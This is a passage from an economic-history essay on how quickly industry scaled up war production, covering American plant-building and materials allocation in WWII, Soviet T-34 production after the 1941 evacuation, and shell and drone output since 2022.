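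The gain over the following year was 60 to 100 percent larger in plants that had been closest to full capacity when the war began. Those plants sent more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism down, and there is some evidence that they replaced near-handmade production with assembly lines sooner. Plants with spare capacity could meet new orders by using it. Ilzetzki's results suggest that pressure can produce real improvements, but only over months and in plants that already exist.

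### Learning in the first year

Learning depends on how many units a plant has made, so it comes much sooner for small products than for large ones. If labour per unit falls by 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles, a factory that has made 256 armoured cars has gone through eight doublings, and the last car takes 17 percent of the labour of the first. At 400 cars a month, the factory gets there in less than three weeks. A shipyard that has built ten ships has gone through only a little over three doublings, and Calship took more than 13 months to deliver its first ship.

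Experience could not have removed the wait for a yard either. Even if Calship's workers had known in January 1941 everything they knew in mid-1943, when they built their fastest ship in 31 days, they would still have waited 134 days to lay a keel. They also could not have matched that 31-day speed without the cranes and shops that the yard acquired later. A government could have saved more time in the first year by ordering those cranes and shops along with the berths, if manufacturers had been able to supply them.

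Learning on the job can also start before the emergency is at its worst. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) finds that shipyards forgot much less of what they had learned than earlier studies had claimed, and perhaps nothing. Rapid forgetting would have made early orders less useful. The British orders of 1940 and the American program of January 1941 got new yards started while the United States was still at peace. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, builders had been working on the Calship yard for 11 months, and its first ship was less than three months from delivery.

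## Factories, tools and workers that already existed

Calship was one of many American war plants that builders started before the United States was at war. Hacker (2025), in *Arsenal of Democracy*, reports that builders had finished 57 percent of the War Department's new plant construction when the country entered the war in December 1941. The speed of American war production from 1942 to 1944 depended heavily on plants ordered in 1940 and 1941, although popular accounts usually begin in December 1941, with carmakers switching to tanks and bombers. It also depended on idle capacity, meaning plant, tools and workers that are unused or under-used when an emergency begins.

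The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 without early orders or a plan for mobilizing industry. Artillery makers typically took 12 to 18 months to get from a first order to quantity production, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020). American factories had completed only 64 tanks when the fighting stopped in November 1918, though they had made 799 by the end of the following March. American troops fought mostly with French and British artillery, tanks and aircraft. In 1943, American factories made 29,497 tanks. The early start doesn't explain the whole difference, because the car industry had grown enormously since 1917 and army officers had spent two decades studying what went wrong.

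### Unemployment and unused plant

In 1939, 11.3 percent of the American civilian labour force had no job, and another 5.9 percent worked on federal relief projects such as planting trees in national parks. Together they made up about one worker in six. Rockoff reports that unemployment averaged 6.0 percent in 1941 and fell to 1.2 percent by 1944. More than half of the fall between 1939 and 1944 therefore came before the country entered the war.

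Factories also had spare capacity. The Depression had cut manufacturing output by a third, and much of the unused plant was still standing. This helped more with some products than others. Steel output peaked during the war at about 1.8 times its 1939 level, and existing mills could supply a good part of the increase. Aluminium output rose nearly sevenfold and magnesium output 72-fold, which required new plants.

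Rockoff thinks people exaggerate how much idle factories and workers help mobilization. The owner of a closed factory has machines but must find managers and workers before making anything, while a busy factory already has a workforce and only needs new production lines. In peacetime the owner of a busy factory has little reason to risk changing products, but wartime contracts that covered all costs and guaranteed a profit removed most of that risk. Ethan Ilzetzki's finding that the busiest aircraft plants improved most under pressure is consistent with Rockoff's view. Idle workers were still useful because the new plants needed staff, and by 1943 new workers were hard to find.

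### Orders before the war

The first large orders for aircraft came from abroad. In 1938 the British and French governments bought five times as many American military aircraft as the American government did, and they were willing to pay for new engine factories. France ordered about $300 million worth of aircraft and engines from 1938 on, but American companies had delivered only a third of them when Germany attacked in the spring of 1940. Companies needed roughly two years to get from a design to quantity production. The United States got most of the benefit, since the factories were still there when its own orders arrived.

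Congress then provided money. In June 1940 the army adopted a $6 billion program to equip 1.2 million men and build enough factories to equip 4 million. Its Ordnance Department, which bought weapons and ammunition, had to start almost from nothing. In July 1940 the country could make only 12 tons of the explosive TNT a day, while a single plant in West Virginia later averaged 125 tons a day. By the end of the year builders had started work on 22 new ammunition plants. They took nine months on average to build a plant for filling shells.

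Critics complained that the army was paying for new plants before it had filled the existing ones with work, though after Pearl Harbor the new plants seemed too few. The complaint had some merit, because a machine tool installed in a half-finished factory made no shells that year. By building new plants, the government accepted that its forces would be short of weapons until about late 1943 in exchange for having far more afterwards.

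Planning had also saved some time. Between the wars, army officers surveyed factories and agreed with their owners what each would make in a war. From 1938 Congress also paid for "educational orders", small purchases that let a company practise making a difficult item. Procurement officials estimated that about 85 percent of the money went on usable goods and equipment and the rest on training.

Machine tools, the lathes and presses that cut and shape metal, were a worse problem. In 1939, about 80 percent of those in the government's arsenals were more than 18 years old. Toolmakers expanded quickly from that year, helped by British and French orders, and by 1941 they were shipping several times as much. Even so, Cancian and colleagues find shortages of machine tools at every stage of the mobilization.

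Because most of the effort before Pearl Harbor went into plants, it hardly shows in the output of weapons for 1941:

| Output | 1941 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 4,052 | 29,497 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,531 | 52,443 |
| Artillery pieces | 10,918 | 98,387 |
| Radar sets | 800 | 11,500 |

Cancian and colleagues, who give these figures, date the full equipping of American forces to late 1943 or early 1944. That is about two years after Pearl Harbor but three and a half years after the June 1940 program. Large warships needed an even earlier start. Before Pearl Harbor, Congress had already authorized every American battleship and fleet carrier that fought in the war.

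### The carmakers

Conversion means switching a factory from its peacetime product to an emergency product. The American car industry was the largest candidate. It built almost three million cars in 1939, and about one American in twenty depended on it for work. Before Pearl Harbor, its executives resisted making a few weapons alongside their cars, arguing that partial conversion was inefficient and that they could convert quickly once they had to. Rockoff calls the argument "self-serving, but not without logic".

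The government began limiting car production in the summer of 1941 and stopped it in February 1942. This freed tens of thousands of subcontractors, many of which could make metal parts for munitions. Carmakers then produced almost 90 percent of aerial bombs. General Motors plants switched from civilian cars to army trucks, which was a fairly small change.

Changing to a less familiar product took longer, and even a new car model could close a plant for months. When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, its output fell from about 1.55 million cars to 400,000 in a year. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that refitting an American car assembly plant still takes 6 to 10 months. A new factory usually takes two years or more in most Western countries, although Tesla's plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in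 eight months.

The carmakers' most valuable contribution was often their people. In August 1940 the army hired Chrysler, which had never made a tank, to build and run a new tank factory. It likewise chose companies to run its ammunition plants for their management and finances rather than their experience with explosives. Quaker Oats, Procter & Gamble and the paint company Sherwin-Williams all ran plants that filled bombs or shells. Their managers knew how to hire thousands of people, buy materials and keep a production line moving. Toolmakers could design fixtures for a gun mount as they had for a car door, and suppliers could stamp or machine a new part.

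Assembly lines were reused much less often. A car line cannot make gunpowder, and a press that shapes steel bumpers may be useless for aluminium wings. The historian Mark Wilson told Kahn that most key weapons, including most aircraft, tanks and ships, came from new factories that the government paid for and companies ran. On this evidence, conversion worked best for trucks, bomb casings and small metal parts, while complete weapons usually needed new factories.

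### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, west of Detroit, combined a new building with experienced managers. In January 1941 Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited the California factory where Consolidated Aircraft was building the B-24 bomber, largely by hand. He proposed to make one an hour on an assembly line. Construction began at Willow Run that spring, and the plant completed its first bomber in September 1942, about 20 months after Sorensen's visit. It took about another year and a half, until the spring of 1944, to reach one an hour.

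Ford spent nearly as long raising output at Willow Run as it had taken to produce the first bomber there. A B-24 has many more parts than a car, and the Army Air Forces kept asking for design changes. These changes could require the factory to alter or replace costly dies and fixtures, whereas a craftsman could easily make a part differently. Tank makers had the same problem and often lost several months of production while retooling for a new model. Workers were also scarce near Willow Run because the area was rural and had little housing.

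Other aircraft companies had been making bombers in smaller plants all along, so the air forces did not have to wait for Ford's Willow Run plant. Its output came too late for the first half of the American war but was very large in 1944. A government that expected a short war would have done better to add shifts and tools at the existing aircraft plants.

### More of what governments were already buying

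Willow Run fits David Edgerton's claim that the war relied on existing products, since the B-24 it built first flew in 1939. He recommends that a government in a hurry license an existing design to more manufacturers before trying to invent anything. During the war, for example, Packard built Rolls-Royce's Merlin aircraft engine under licence in the United States. This saved Packard most of the design and testing, though it still had to tool a factory.

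The American record supports Edgerton on broad types of weapon more than on particular models. Only 4 of the 19 main aircraft models that the United States used in the war had been built by mid-1940. Aircraft factories mostly produced light bombers and low-altitude fighters in 1940 and 1941 because better designs were not ready. The army also had no first-rate medium tank in 1940 and took several years to standardize on the Sherman. These aircraft and tanks were new versions of weapons that armies already bought, but they still took engineers months or years of work.

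Edgerton and Wilson can both be right, since new factories can make existing products. A planner who chooses an existing design shortens the stages before production but still has to wait for any new factory.

### Whether mobilization raised productivity

The economist Robert Gordon thinks the war made American industry permanently more productive. According to a review of his work published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, he believes the Depression and the war led to an exceptionally inventive period in technology and organization. He argues that wartime pressure forced companies to learn, and that Willow Run's output of a bomber an hour shows how much they could, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

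Alexander Field disagrees in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018). He argues that making huge numbers of ships, aircraft and munitions had little relevance after the war, because the country never again needed that mix of goods. Workers who had learned to build a B-24 quickly had little use for that skill once the orders stopped.

Field's main evidence is total factor productivity, or output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) estimates that it fell in manufacturing by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, a total fall of roughly 10 percent over each period.

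Workers can quickly become more productive at making a new product, as they did with Liberty ships, and still produce less than they did before switching to it. Suppose a worker makes $100 worth of refrigerators a day. When her factory converts to gun mounts, she makes only $40 worth a day at first and $80 worth a year later. Her productivity in gun mounts has doubled, but she still produces a fifth less than before the war. The whole economy went through this change, and many factories then had to convert back.

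Field's argument is stronger than Gordon's for manufacturing in the 1940s. The wartime productivity figures are unreliable because it is hard to compare the value of a bomber with that of a car when nobody is selling cars. Comparing 1941 with 1948 avoids most of this problem, and productivity still fell. Gordon could answer that plants and methods from the war may have raised productivity after 1948, which Field's comparison would miss. Gordon had earlier estimated that companies and the government spent about $29 billion on factories and equipment during the war. Some of these had peacetime uses, such as the aluminium works that went on to supply civilian customers.

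If Field is right, American industry produced so much because it used many more workers, hours and machines, not because it used them better overall. A country that entered an emergency with full employment and busy factories would then find it much harder to achieve the same increase.

### Artillery shells since 2022

Western governments faced this problem after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Ukraine fired artillery shells much faster than its allies could make them, and the allies had little idle factory capacity to bring back into use. Harrison (2026) writes in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War* that the large, under-used industry of the 1940s is "not easily replicated today", and that American weapons production lines have limited excess capacity.

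The United States was making about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre shells a month when the war in Ukraine began. It aimed for 100,000 a month by October 2025, but output was only around 40,000 that summer, and officials moved the target into 2026. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and by the deadline its members had delivered about half. Output grew quickly by peacetime standards, but much more slowly than these governments' targets required.

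A shell needs a forged steel body, a propellant charge to fire it, an explosive filling and a fuze. Extra shifts can produce more of each only until the presses, mixing vessels and trained workers are fully occupied. After that a company has to order more equipment, and specialized forging and forming machines can take a year or more to arrive. A new plant in Mesquite, Texas, opened in May 2024 with machines from Turkey but was still behind schedule a year later.

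Getting more explosives was even harder. The United States had stopped making TNT in 1986 and relied on imports, including from Poland. The army did not order a new TNT plant, in Kentucky, until November 2024, and it will take years to build. Extra shell bodies are of little use without explosive to fill them, so the supply of TNT partly determined how soon more shells could be ready.

Funding was limited in this case, and hesitation caused some of the delay. European companies wanted long contracts before building plants that might stand empty after a ceasefire, and governments were slow to sign them. In 1940, the American government dealt with the same fear by paying for the plants itself. If European governments had done so in the spring of 2022, they would probably have saved a year or more, though the new plants could not have supplied the shells Ukraine needed that summer.

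### Drones from workshops

Production of small drones expanded much more easily. The most common type in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using a camera on its nose, often into a target. According to Denain and Rivière, producers started in workshops, without ordinary factories, and reached more than two million drones a year.

Workshops could build FPV drones in large numbers because existing factories already made the parts. An FPV drone consists mostly of a frame, four motors and propellers, a battery, a radio, a camera and a small control board. Hobbyists were racing similar machines before the war, and suppliers, mostly in China, sold the parts to anyone. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, so even two million drones with one camera each would use less than 0.03 percent of them. Assembly needs a bench, a soldering iron and some practice,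 so a new workshop could start in weeks.

Those parts factories were already in use, but they were so large compared with the demand for drones that diverting a little of their output was enough. This worked nearly as well as having idle capacity. But the Ukrainian workshops depended on foreign suppliers, so Chinese export controls could slow production. Drones also could not fully replace shells, because they carry less explosive, fly badly in some weather and lose contact with their pilots when the enemy jams the radio link.

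### Measuring how much of a ramp was new capacity

A rise in output says little about how fast a country can build new capacity unless one knows what was already there. Let Q₀ be output when the emergency begins and Q₁ output at the later date. Let F be the most that the plants already standing could have made, running full shifts and after any conversion. The share of the increase that came from new capacity is then

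(Q₁ − F) / (Q₁ − Q₀).

For American TNT, F (the output possible without new plants) was about 12 tons a day in July 1940, because no ordinary factory could readily convert to making it. The West Virginia plant alone later made 125 tons a day, so new capacity accounted for at least 90 percent of the increase. For steel, the share was smaller. If mills were running at 65 percent of capacity in 1939, they could have raised output to about 1.54 times the 1939 level without new plants. Output rose to 1.8 times that level, so new capacity would have supplied about a third of the increase.

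F is often uncertain. The wartime plants that made butadiene from alcohol eventually produced nearly twice their rated capacity, so official ratings can understate existing capacity. For drones, F has to include the parts makers as well as the workshops, because most of the difficult manufacturing took place in factories that already existed. Counting only the workshops would make almost the whole increase look new.

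The date when new capacity was ordered also matters. The new aircraft factory at Willow Run completed its first bomber nine months after Pearl Harbor, but 20 months after Sorensen's visit to California. The longer figure is the better guide for a government that enters an emergency with no plant under construction.

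## Moving an industry and making one product: Soviet tanks after 1941

The Soviet Union already had a large arms industry when Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, but much of it stood in the path of the German army. One of the most important plants, in Kharkov in eastern Ukraine, had designed the T-34, the Red Army's new medium tank. That autumn its managers moved it by train to the Urals, the mountains between European Russia and Siberia. More than a thousand other enterprises moved east. Soviet factories nevertheless made 24,700 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1942, almost four times as many as in 1941 and four times as many as Germany made that year.

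### Moving factories by rail

The government had no evacuation plan. Soviet doctrine held that the army would stop any invader at the border, and officers who thought otherwise had risked arrest. But Stalin acted quickly once the war began, according to the economic historian Mark Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2008). On the second day he told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving it to the Urals, and on the third he set up a committee to organize the evacuation of industry.

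Officials tried to send each factory to an existing plant with power, buildings and some housing. The tank industry's first move shows how this could work when there was time. On 5 July the government ordered the Kirov factory's diesel engine shop to move to a turbine works in Sverdlovsk. Workers kept all of each section's equipment together on one train. All 16 trains had left by 23 July, carrying 1,022 pieces of equipment, 3,260 employees and about 6,000 relatives, and had arrived by 15 August. Ermolov (2010), in *Evakuatsiya predpriyatii sovetskoi tankovoi promyshlennosti v 1941 g.*, an archival study of the tank factories' evacuation, calls the organization exemplary. Even so, the new plant made only 204 of the 500 engines planned for 1941.

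*Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, gives the usual count of 1,523 large enterprises moved in 1941 and 1942. The count is a poor measure of how much industry the country saved, because a factory counts as one whether it arrived whole or lost most of its workers. The equipment of Kharkov's tractor factory was to go to five different plants. A Leningrad tank factory moved to Chkalov and had not finished unloading when the government decided to move it again, to Omsk. Some plants that left in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 for lack of workers. Harrison roughly estimates that the evacuation involved up to an eighth of Soviet industry's assets.

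### From Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil

The Kharkov tank works moved to Nizhny Tagil, where a railway wagon factory built in the 1930s still had large empty floors. The factory also had its own metalworks and power supply, according to www1.ru's *Kak v SSSR naladili vypusk T-34 i pobedili v Velikoi Otechestvennoi voine* (2026).

The government ordered the move on 12 September, when the Germans were about to encircle the Soviet armies near Kiev. Half the tank-making equipment was to leave by 10 November, with the workers who used it. The other half was to keep making at least seven tanks a day in Kharkov and follow only after the first half was producing again. The orders specified 3,000 railway wagons and wooden houses for 40,000 people. Ermolov admires the planning but finds it detached from reality. On 7 October, as the front to the south gave way, the head of the tank ministry ordered everything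 out within nine days. The last of 43 trains left on 19 October, according to History of War's *T-34 Medium Tank Production*, and German troops entered the city six days later.

The evacuation moved most of the machines but only a minority of the workers. It brought 2,859 production workers, about 16 percent of the number in 1940, and 1,456 of the 3,591 engineers and technicians. Managers filled some of the gaps with people from half a dozen other places, including 900 conscripted in Moscow. By the end of February builders had finished housing for 20,000 people, much of it in dugouts. Many of the dugouts flooded in the spring, and some workers ran away.

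The first tank left the new works on 18 December, 60 days after the last train left Kharkov. Workers completed 25 by the end of the month from parts brought from Kharkov, according to Memorial Pobeda 79's *RP79TT*, a commemorative page. Making new parts in volume took longer. Kharkov had built 939 tanks between the start of July and the evacuation, or about 260 a month. An order of 27 December, which Tank Archives (2019) reproduces, called for 430 from Nizhny Tagil in January. The plant missed its plan for the first quarter of 1942, according to Military Review's *T-34*, so it probably did not regain Kharkov's pace until the spring, about six months after the move.

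Other factories covered part of the gap. The tractor works in Stalingrad had begun making T-34s before the invasion and made about 1,000 more by the end of the year. According to *Barbarossa* (Harrison 1992), total deliveries of T-34s and heavy KV tanks fell only from 540 a month to 400 in late 1941. But the army lost this quarter of its supply during the battle for Moscow, when it most needed tanks.

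### Output from 1940 to 1943

| Year | T-34s | All tanks and self-propelled guns |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 183 | 2,800 |
| 1941 | about 2,900 | 6,600 |
| 1942 | about 12,500 | 24,700 |
| 1943 | about 20,000, including early 1944 | 24,000 |

The totals in the last column come from Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*. The T-34 figures are less certain. Those for 1940 and 1941 are sums of History of War's numbers for each factory, and the one for 1942 comes from heltaher, a personal website. Subtracting these from the 35,595 tanks of the original model leaves about 20,000 for 1943 and the first months of 1944, when factories were switching to a version with a larger gun.

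Total Soviet war production was within 5 percent of its peak by the last quarter of 1942, about 18 months after the invasion. German output did not begin to level off until 1944.

### Factories new to the T-34

The Krasnoye Sormovo shipyard in Gorky did not have to move, but it had a harder start than the evacuated works. On 1 July 1941 the government ordered it to make T-34s, and officials set a target of 710 by the end of the year, but it made only 161. The archival article *Nado razduvat delo … vovsyu* describes what went wrong. The yard's engineers had to redo most of the drawings to suit their own equipment. They never received the lathe for machining the ring on which the turret turns, so trucks carried the rings to Moscow and back. Suppliers delivered late or refused outright. The yard did not reach the monthly rate planned for January until July 1942. By then its director had lost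 his job and faced trial, and his successor had begun making more parts in-house.

The tractor factory in Chelyabinsk, by contrast, completed its first T-34 in August 1942, 32 days after receiving the order. It had been making parts for the tank since late 1941. Uralmash, a heavy machinery works that already made T-34 hulls and turrets, took 49 days. A factory's experience making parts of the tank mattered more than whether it had been moved.

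### Plants meant for peace and war

The evidence is mixed for the common explanation that output rose because Soviet planners had built their tractor factories to switch to tanks in a war. Melnikov (2021) finds that the new tractor plants at Stalingrad, Kharkov and Chelyabinsk failed to start tank production in the early 1930s and again at the end of the decade. Locomotive and shipbuilding works with long experience of building machinery in series had to build the tanks instead. Stalingrad and Chelyabinsk began producing tanks in earnest only in 1940, and the wartime works at Chelyabinsk made very little use of tractor methods.

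The big plants were still valuable for their buildings, foundries, forges and power, much as American carmakers contributed managers and toolmakers more often than assembly lines. Factories had also spent the 1930s learning to make weapons with interchangeable parts, despite resistance from engineers used to fitting each part by hand. Harrison thinks this experience was critical to wartime production, even though the army quickly lost most of the tanks and aircraft the factories had made while gaining it.

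### Few models

Harrison (2000) argues that Soviet industry outproduced Germany's mainly through mass production of a small number of designs. At the beginning of 1944 Germany was making 18 types of tank and armoured vehicle to the Soviet Union's six, and 42 types of aircraft to its 18. Long production runs let a factory buy tools for one job and keep using them, and they let workers become more efficient with practice instead of starting again on a new model.

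Harrison reaches this conclusion by elimination. Soviet industry was less productive than Germany's before the war, had no better access to usable resources and had no clearly better plans, which leaves the way it organized production as the explanation. This method can miss other causes, and Harrison says that better figures are needed. German output per munitions worker also rose by almost three-quarters between 1941 and 1943, before Albert Speer, the armaments minister, cut the number of models in early 1944. Germany therefore made large gains without narrowing its range to the Soviet level. Soviet production was also less uniform than its reputation. Eight long production runs accounted for 60 percent of wartime aircraft, but the other 62 runs averaged only about 900 aircraft each.

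Keeping to one tank put Soviet crews at a disadvantage in combat. By the summer of 1943 Germany had the Tiger, a heavy tank that could destroy a T-34 from two kilometres away. A Soviet tank commander recalled that his own gun could damage a Tiger only from 500 metres or less. The T-34 with a larger gun did not arrive in numbers until 1944. At the Omsk works that year it cost only about 1 percent more than the old model, according to Tank Archives' *T-34 Prices* (2018), so expense was not the main obstacle. Changing over earlier would have interrupted production when the army was losing tanks very fast. That was a good reason to wait in 1942, but a weaker one by early 1943, when output had levelled off.

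### Simpler parts

Engineers also made the tank easier to build. According to Military Review, they simplified 770 parts and eliminated 5,641. They replaced rubber-tyred wheels with steel ones, partly because rubber had run short. A new turret was suited to machine moulding, and Uralmash stamped other turrets from plate on a 10,000-ton press.

At Nizhny Tagil the welding specialist Evgeny Paton introduced machines that welded hulls automatically, which cut the labour on a hull to about a fifth of what it had been. In January 1942 his team had one side of a test hull welded by hand and the other by machine, and gunners fired at both. By Paton's account, the hand-welded seam failed at the first hits, while the machine-welded side withstood seven.

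Machining a hull eventually took 80 standard hours instead of 260. These figures cover only hull machining, though some popular accounts give them for a whole tank. Estimates for a complete T-34 run from about 9,000 hours down to about 3,100. The price that the Kharkov works and its successor charged fell from 433,100 roubles in 1940 to 251,900 in 1941, 162,100 in 1942 and 136,600 in 1943. Officials set prices, but Harrison says they kept them roughly in line with costs.

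Some savings came at once. By December 1941 the workers in Gorky made the parts of a hull in 36 hours, compared with 200 before the war, and assembled them in two days instead of nine. Because they had built fewer than 200 tanks by then, much of this gain must have come from the design changes rather than from practice.

### Taking from everything else

Lower prices explain only part of the roughly 4.3-fold rise in T-34 output in 1942. The price at the main works fell by 36 percent, so the same money bought about 1.55 times as many tanks. If that price is a fair guide to costs elsewhere, the resources going into T-34s still had to grow to about 2.8 times their previous level (4.3/1.55). The true figure was probably higher, because the newer producers charged more.

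Some of those resources came from longer hours. The average industrial week rose from 41 hours before June 1940 to 54 or 55 in 1942. In engineering and metalworking, value added in 1942 was 2.47 times the 1940 level per worker and 1.82 times per hour. Longer hours accounted for about a third of the gain per worker, measured on a logarithmic scale. Productivity in civilian industry may have fallen over the same period, according to Harrison's *Total output and the productivity of labour in Soviet industry, 1940-1945*.

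The rest came out of the civilian economy. By 1942 the war took more than 60 percent of national output. Allowing for shrinking stocks, investment had fallen to zero, and consumption per person was about 40 percent below its prewar level. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians a day died prematurely that year. In the labour camps, one prisoner in five died of hunger, cold and overwork. Harrison doubts that the country could have kept this up for more than a few months longer.

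Stripping the civilian economy also threatened tank production, because the plants needed steel, coal and electricity, and their workers needed food. Between the first and second halves of 1941, coal and power supplies fell by a third and steel by as much as half. The loss of territory caused much of the decline, but the government made it worse by moving labour and materials into weapons production without keeping enough for the industries that supplied the weapons plants.

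Allied aid made up about 5 percent of the resources available to the Soviet economy in 1942 and 10 percent in 1943 and 1944. Soviet factories made nearly all the army's weapons but hardly any military trucks, and the army depended heavily on imported vehicles, fuel, food and radios. Without those imports, the government would have had to take people and factories away from tank production. Most of the aid arrived after the great rise in tank output, so it probably did more to sustain production than to start it.

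### Defects

Until the spring of 1942 most of the tanks lacked some of their instruments, headlights or the crew intercom. By that autumn the quality of new T-34s had become so poor that the ministry held a conference of the tank factories in Nizhny Tagil, where officials harshly criticized the factory managers. Over the next year engineers restored rubber-tyred wheels and added better air filters and a five-speed gearbox.

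Some of the neglect made sense. A Soviet tank lasted little more than three months at the front, so making a part that would run for years was often wasted effort. But a crew without an intercom was more likely to lose its tank early, and a gearbox that failed on the march wasted all the labour that had gone into the tank. The factories were right to give up finish and long life, but some of their other savings probably caused the army to lose more tanks.

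### A plan or an improvisation?

Soviet historians long presented the evacuation as a success of socialist planning. Ermolov objects that they judged it by the number of factories moved and the date each restarted, and ignored the workers and equipment that were lost. Harrison calls the evacuation improvisation, and doubts that it makes sense to ask whether officials could have managed it more efficiently.

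An earlier evacuation order would have saved people and machines at the Kirov factory in Leningrad. Its diesel shop left in July with its full staff, but the government put off moving the rest until 26 August, and three days later German troops cut the last railway out of the city. The case for moving the Kharkov works earlier is less clear. If it had moved in July, the army would have lost most of the 939 tanks the works made before leaving. The first stage of the September plan needed eight weeks, so it would have had to begin by the end of August to finish before the Germans arrived, and at that time the front near Kiev still seemed likely to hold. Preparing the site and housing at Nizhny Tagil that summer would have cost little and kept the choice open.

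The evidence suggests that the move was mostly improvised, though parts of it were well planned. One manager recalled that setting up a press for turret parts in Chelyabinsk would have taken four to six months in peacetime, but the crew slept beside it and had it working within a fortnight. At the city's tank factory, a separate plant, managers installed some machines in unfinished buildings without pouring concrete foundations. These efforts greatly shortened installation, but the workers already knew what each machine was for.

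### A tank that already existed

The move to Nizhny Tagil interrupted production of the T-34, a tank that crews at the front already used. The drawings, designers and most of the machines survived. Restarting production under those conditions took months, but that is little evidence of how long a new invention would take.

The T-34's early history is a better guide to how long a new tank takes to reach mass production. Designers had been working on it since 1937, and in June 1940 the Soviet leadership ordered 600 from Kharkov and 100 from Stalingrad by the end of the year. Kharkov, an experienced tank works with no enemy nearby, made 183, and Stalingrad made none. Kharkov averaged 92 a month in the first half of 1941 and reached about 260 a month only after the invasion, more than a year after the order.

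## Directing scarce inputs by order: war production boards, ventilators and masks

The Soviet government owned its factories and could move steel between them, but most American steel mills belonged to private companies. In 1941 the army, the navy and the shipyards all wanted the mills' steel at once. American officials first tried to allocate it by ranking contracts by urgency. That system had broken down by the spring of 1942, and a stricter one replaced it in 1943. Officials used a system derived from both in 2020, when hospitals ran short of ventilators and masks.

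### How a priority rating works

A priority rating is a government order that puts one buyer's contracts ahead of others. A supplier with more orders than it can fill must complete the highest-rated ones first, regardless of when they arrived. During the Second World War, American contractors could pass their ratings on to their own suppliers. A company with an A-1 contract for tanks could place A-1 orders for armour plate, and the steel mill had to fill those before it made steel for refrigerators.

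A priority rating determines which buyers are served first but does not limit how much they can buy. Suppose a mill makes 1,000 tons of steel a month. If buyers with top ratings want 400 tons, their orders are filled and 600 tons remain for everyone else. If they want 1,500 tons, a third of what they ordered goes unfilled and other buyers get nothing, including a railway that needs a few tons to keep delivering coal to the mill.

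The mill then has to choose among buyers with the same rating, and the wartime rule was to serve whoever had ordered first. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history of the wartime administration, says that the navy, for example, might receive electrical equipment for ships a year from launching while the army waited for equipment it needed immediately.

### Too many top ratings

The first ratings, in 1940, were A, B and C, each with ten grades. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff's *The Paradox of Planning* (1996), they lost their value because officials tended to rate everything A-1. An official who gave a contract that rating could escape blame if it finished late. Contractors did the same with their suppliers. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten new grades, and it later added AA and AAA above them. A top rating had become a "hunting license" that let a company look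 for steel but did not ensure that it would find any.

The underlying problem was that the armed services had ordered more than the country could make. In the first half of 1942, they and other agencies placed over $100 billion of contracts, more than the economy had produced in its best peacetime year. In January, the War Production Board had estimated that industry could make about $40 billion of war goods that year, but the services' programs came to about $60 billion. Industry made 10 percent more than the estimate, which was still far less than the programs required.

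Much of the steel also went to the wrong places. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the builders of escort vessels urgently needed it to fight submarines. Biddle and Biddle (2020) recount in *Wartime Lessons for Industrial Mobilization in a Time of Pandemic* that the Higgins shipyard had to give up a contract for cargo ships because it could not get steel. Meanwhile, scrap dealers were hoarding 2 million tons of metal in the hope of a higher price. Machines could be just as hard to find. One company might be searching desperately for a machine that another company down the street had greased, wrapped and stored.

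### Allotting metal by quantity

In 1942 the War Production Board tried making each plant apply to Washington for a long list of materials, but it had too few staff to run the system. That November it announced the Controlled Materials Plan, the work of investment banker Ferdinand Eberstadt. *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), the Board's instructions to companies, covered carbon steel, alloy steel, copper and aluminium.

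Under the plan, the agencies that bought war goods estimated how much of each metal they needed. The Board compared the total with the expected supply and allotted each agency a fixed quantity. The agency divided this among its main contractors, who passed part of it on to their suppliers. Each order carried an allotment number down to the mill, which worked like a ration ticket. Cheating could bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Seven agencies took part at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).

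For the fourth quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, but the Board expected a supply of only about 15.4 million. It allotted them 16.9 million, or 86 percent of their request. An agency that got less steel than it wanted had to cut its program, and would then order fewer engines and tyres and need fewer workers. By rationing a few metals, the Board could shrink the whole war program to a size that industry could manage.

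Rationing metal did not help when finished parts were scarce. In one quarter, shipyards might have plenty of steel but too few valves or motors. In February 1943 the Board therefore began approving delivery schedules for the scarcest parts, and it could move orders from an overloaded factory to one with spare capacity.

### Whether the plan sped up production

In his 1951 history, the journalist Eliot Janeway gave the Controlled Materials Plan much of the credit for American war production, and most later historians agreed. Munitions output rose from just over $30 billion in 1942 to nearly $60 billion in 1943. Cancian and colleagues also list the need for central planning among the lessons of past mobilizations.

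Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to explain this rise. It became compulsory in July 1943, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Copper production peaked in June and aluminium in October. In the third quarter, the agencies passed on only 93 percent of the carbon steel allotted to them, which suggests that the ration tickets were no longer worth much. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think munitions were slow to arrive in 1942 mainly because factories take time to build.

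Their argument about total output is convincing, because their statistical tests show its growth speeding up in January 1942 and slowing around the end of 1943, with no clear change in between. A defender of the plan could answer that agencies knew from November 1942 that cuts were coming and may have adjusted early, but the monthly figures should also have shown an early adjustment. A better defence is that the plan was meant to improve the mix of goods as well as the total. An index that adds together tanks, ships and shells cannot show whether escort vessels got their steel sooner.

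### The Defense Production Act

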